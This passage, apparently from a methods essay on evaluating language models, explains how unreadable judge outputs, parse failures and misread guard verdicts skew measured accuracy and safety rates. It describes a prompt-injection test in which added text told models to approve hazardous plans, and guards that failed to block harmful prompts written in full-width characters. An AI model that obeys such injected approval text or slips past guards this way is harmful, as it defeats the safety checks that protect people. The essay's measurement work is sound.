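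Xu and colleagues logged these replies and dropped them. They justify this by noting that each cause's share of the failures differed by no more than one percentage point between the original and altered answers. This reasonably supports comparing the two groups, but it doesn't show that failures are unrelated to the score. A 0 or 11 from a judge probably represents a very low or very high rating, so dropping those replies removes extreme ratings.

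They also estimate that truncated replies could hardly affect their results. But truncation caused only 11% to 47% of the failures, depending on the judge, so a bound on all the missing scores is more convincing. If 0.9% of scores are missing from each group, they can change the difference between two averages on this scale by at most about 0.08 points. Negative cues lowered GPT-4.1's scores by 0.36 points, so missing scores cannot explain that result.

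Longer replies fail more often, and failure rates differ between judges. In *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering*, Katzy, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked eight judges to review code comments in English, Dutch, Greek, Polish and Chinese. Using four kinds of prompt, they asked for JSON containing a list of errors and an overall label. Most judges rarely failed, but GPT-OSS 20B's replies were unusable for more than 20% of prompts because of malformed JSON, endless repetition and refusals that ignored the format.

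Some replies were valid JSON with empty fields. Qwen3-VL-235B's output almost always parsed, but when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, more than 60% of its Polish replies and more than 80% of its Dutch ones were empty. A program that only counts the errors listed in a reply would record these comments as having no errors. Constrained decoding would not solve this unless the schema also required a label, and even then the label might not reflect a real judgment.

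These judges rated comments for quality, not safety, but a safety evaluation in several languages could fail the same way. An average over all judges, languages and prompts would hide the problem, since the worst failures occurred in a few combinations. Splitting a review into parts adds risk. One prompting method used seven calls per review, and if each call failed independently 2% of the time, about 13% of reviews would lack at least one part.

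### Extracting answers by pattern matching

Many evaluations require a model to end with a fixed phrase and then search its output for that phrase. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard et al., 2026) tested this method on 36 models and 15 tasks, using the phrase "Final answer:". It compared the results with labels from a large language model, which agreed with human annotators on 97.5% of a sample.

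On mathematics problems with free-form answers, the search failed on more than 60% of Llama-3 70B's outputs and about 20% of Qwen-3 32B's. An answer can also be lost after extraction, when the program compares it with the reference and fails to recognize a match, as it might with "2.00" and "2$". The researchers measured the two losses separately, in percentage points of accuracy:

| Model and task | Total change | From unreadable answers | From failed matches |
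|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B, mathematics | −5.4 | −0.8 | −4.6 |
| Llama-3 70B, mathematics | −30.4 | −29.0 | −1.4 |
| Qwen-3 32B, mathematics | −10.3 | −2.6 | −7.7 |
| Qwen-3 32B, multiple choice | −23.8 | −0.5 | −23.3 |
| Gemma-3 27B, finding answers in a text | −28.7 | 0.0 | −28.7 |

Llama-3 70B lost far more than Llama-3 8B and fell about 13 places in the mathematics ranking as a result. Bigger models usually kept to the format better, but exceptions like this make size a poor guide to any particular model.

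The program counted every unreadable answer as wrong. This lowered Qwen-3 32B's score by only 2.6 points, although a fifth of its answers were unreadable, so most of those answers must have been wrong anyway. For Llama-3 70B, close to half of the unreadable answers seem to have been correct. The same scoring rule can therefore be much less accurate for one model than for another.

The last row of the table shows that a parse failure rate of zero doesn't guarantee a correct reading. Gemma almost always used the required phrase, but its answers were often too wordy to match the reference.

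Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues avoided the search by training a small classifier that reads the question, the reference and the whole output, then returns the probability that the answer is correct. On one set of mathematics problems, the classifier agreed with the reference labels 93.7% of the time, compared with 73.3% for pattern matching. The same large model labelled both the training data and the test data, so the classifier may share some of that model's errors.

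### What safety studies do with a missing verdict

Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, sends models the same safety prompts many times. A judge labels each reply as safe and coherent, harmful, a failure to refuse, gibberish, or a mixture of harm and gibberish, or as "unknown" if none of these applies. Every label except safe and coherent counts as a failure, including "unknown".

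This rule gives the upper bound on a model's failure rate. It made no difference at temperature 0, because the judge returned no unknown verdicts in 9,000 replies per model. But those replies came from 90 prompts, each sent 100 times, so they are weaker evidence of a reliable judge than replies to 9,000 different prompts would be.

Counting gibberish as a failure had a much larger effect. Gemma 3N E4B failed 11.4 times as often as GPT-OSS 20B when gibberish did not count, but only 2.5 times as often when it did, because 6.1% of GPT-OSS 20B's replies were gibberish. The judge could still return a valid label for these replies, so the ratios differ because of how failure is defined, not because data is missing.

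Counting unknown verdicts as unsafe is cautious when researchers measure how often a model misbehaves, but it inflates the detection rate when they measure how well a detector works, because every unreadable reply to a dangerous input counts as a successful detection. This is how Opus's detection rate could rise from 28.1% to 83.0%.

Mahaboob Ali and colleagues recorded a reply as null if their program found no verdict in it, and they treated null differently in two of their experiments. In the sequence test, they counted null as "not a hazard", a rule they acknowledge is lenient. In a test of prompt injection, they showed each model six hazardous plans, then repeated the plans with added text telling the model to approve them. They dropped a plan if the model had not flagged or refused the original version, because the added text could not reverse an objection the model had never made.

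DeepSeek-v4-flash gave no readable verdict on any of the six original plans, so there was nothing to score. The function that calculates the rate returns zero for an empty list, so the results file listed the share of DeepSeek's verdicts changed by the injections as 0%, with a confidence interval from zero to zero. In a table, this would have looked like perfect resistance, while two other models' verdicts changed on three to five of the six plans, depending on the injection. The researchers noticed the error and report DeepSeek as not measured. They did not keep the raw replies from that run, so they cannot determine what DeepSeek wrote.

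Their program also has a fallback that can misread a verdict. If it finds no verdict in JSON, it searches the reply for the words "refuse", "flag" and "allow", in that order, and accepts the first one it finds. A reply such as "I see no reason to refuse this, so allow it" would count as a refusal.

### A verdict read at the wrong token

Software can also misread a verdict when there is no text to parse, as in the false block rate of zero that *Unread or Unenforced?* traces to reading a guard's label scores too early. With invented numbers, the error looks like this for a harmful prompt:

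| Position | Probability of "safe" | Probability of "unsafe" | Total | Recorded verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token, where the guard writes a line break | 0.00003 | 0.00001 | 0.00004 | safe |
| Token where the verdict belongs | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.99 | unsafe |

The software only compares the two scores, so it always produces a verdict, even when both scores are negligible. If "safe" scores slightly higher at the first token for every prompt, the guard appears to block nothing. When their verdicts are read correctly, the two guards in the study block about 98% and 99% of harmful prompts in plain text.

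The low total reveals the error and a related one, in which software reads the right position but looks up the wrong version of the label. This can happen because many tokenizers have separate tokens for a word with and without a space before it.

The researchers report the average total for each run. That average would still be about 0.95 if 5% of prompts failed with a total near zero, so a count of prompts with low totals would be more informative. The total also can't show whether a programmer has swapped the two labels, but running the guard on harmful prompts that it is known to block would catch that.

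A total near one also makes a zero more credible. One guard blocked none of 100 harmful prompts written in full-width characters, a wide form of ordinary letters, while the other blocked 85.

The study's second measurement tests whether a guard's internal activations show that it has understood an encoded prompt. For most of the 19 encodings, the test was not reliable enough to give an answer. In those cases the software returns no value instead of "false", so a missing result is not counted as evidence that the guard failed to understand the prompt.

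### Reporting and testing

Researchers should publish the unreadable share for each model, language and prompt, because an average would hide the worst cases in Katzy and colleagues' results. Separating the causes also helps. Mahaboob Ali and colleagues distinguish refusals, missing calls, technical failures and scored answers. In an earlier run on 200 sequences, 65 were missing for DeepSeek because calls were never made or failed, not because the model refused.

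The bounds can be calculated from just three counts: outputs judged unsafe, unreadable verdicts and total outputs. If the bounds are too far apart to be useful, people can label the outputs whose verdicts were unreadable. In the example at the start, one person could read all 100. For a larger number, people could label a random sample, plus some outputs with readable verdicts to check that they apply the same standard as the judge.

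Researchers who keep the raw replies can correct a faulty parser without running the models again. *Unread or Unenforced?* rescored its stored replies and found that its first rule, which required an exact match, had marked correctly decoded text as wrong. Raw replies can also confirm a suspicious result. Claude Haiku 4.5 allowed all 482 toxin stand-ins, which could have been a default value in the software. But its 844 replies contained 727 different explanations, most of them specific to the sequence.

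A parser also needs tests with known answers before the evaluation starts, including replies that it should not be able to read:

| Test input | Correct result |
|---|---|
| `{"verdict": "unsafe"}` | unsafe |
| The same object inside a Markdown fence | unsafe |
| `{"verdict": ""}` | unreadable |
| `{"verdict": "unsafe", "quote": "rm -r "old logs""}` | unreadable |
| `I see no reason to call this unsafe.` | unreadable |
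| An empty list of verdicts | no rate |

A more lenient parser might recover "unsafe" from the fourth reply, where only the quote is broken. Using one is reasonable if the researchers decide to do so before they see the results and apply it to every model.
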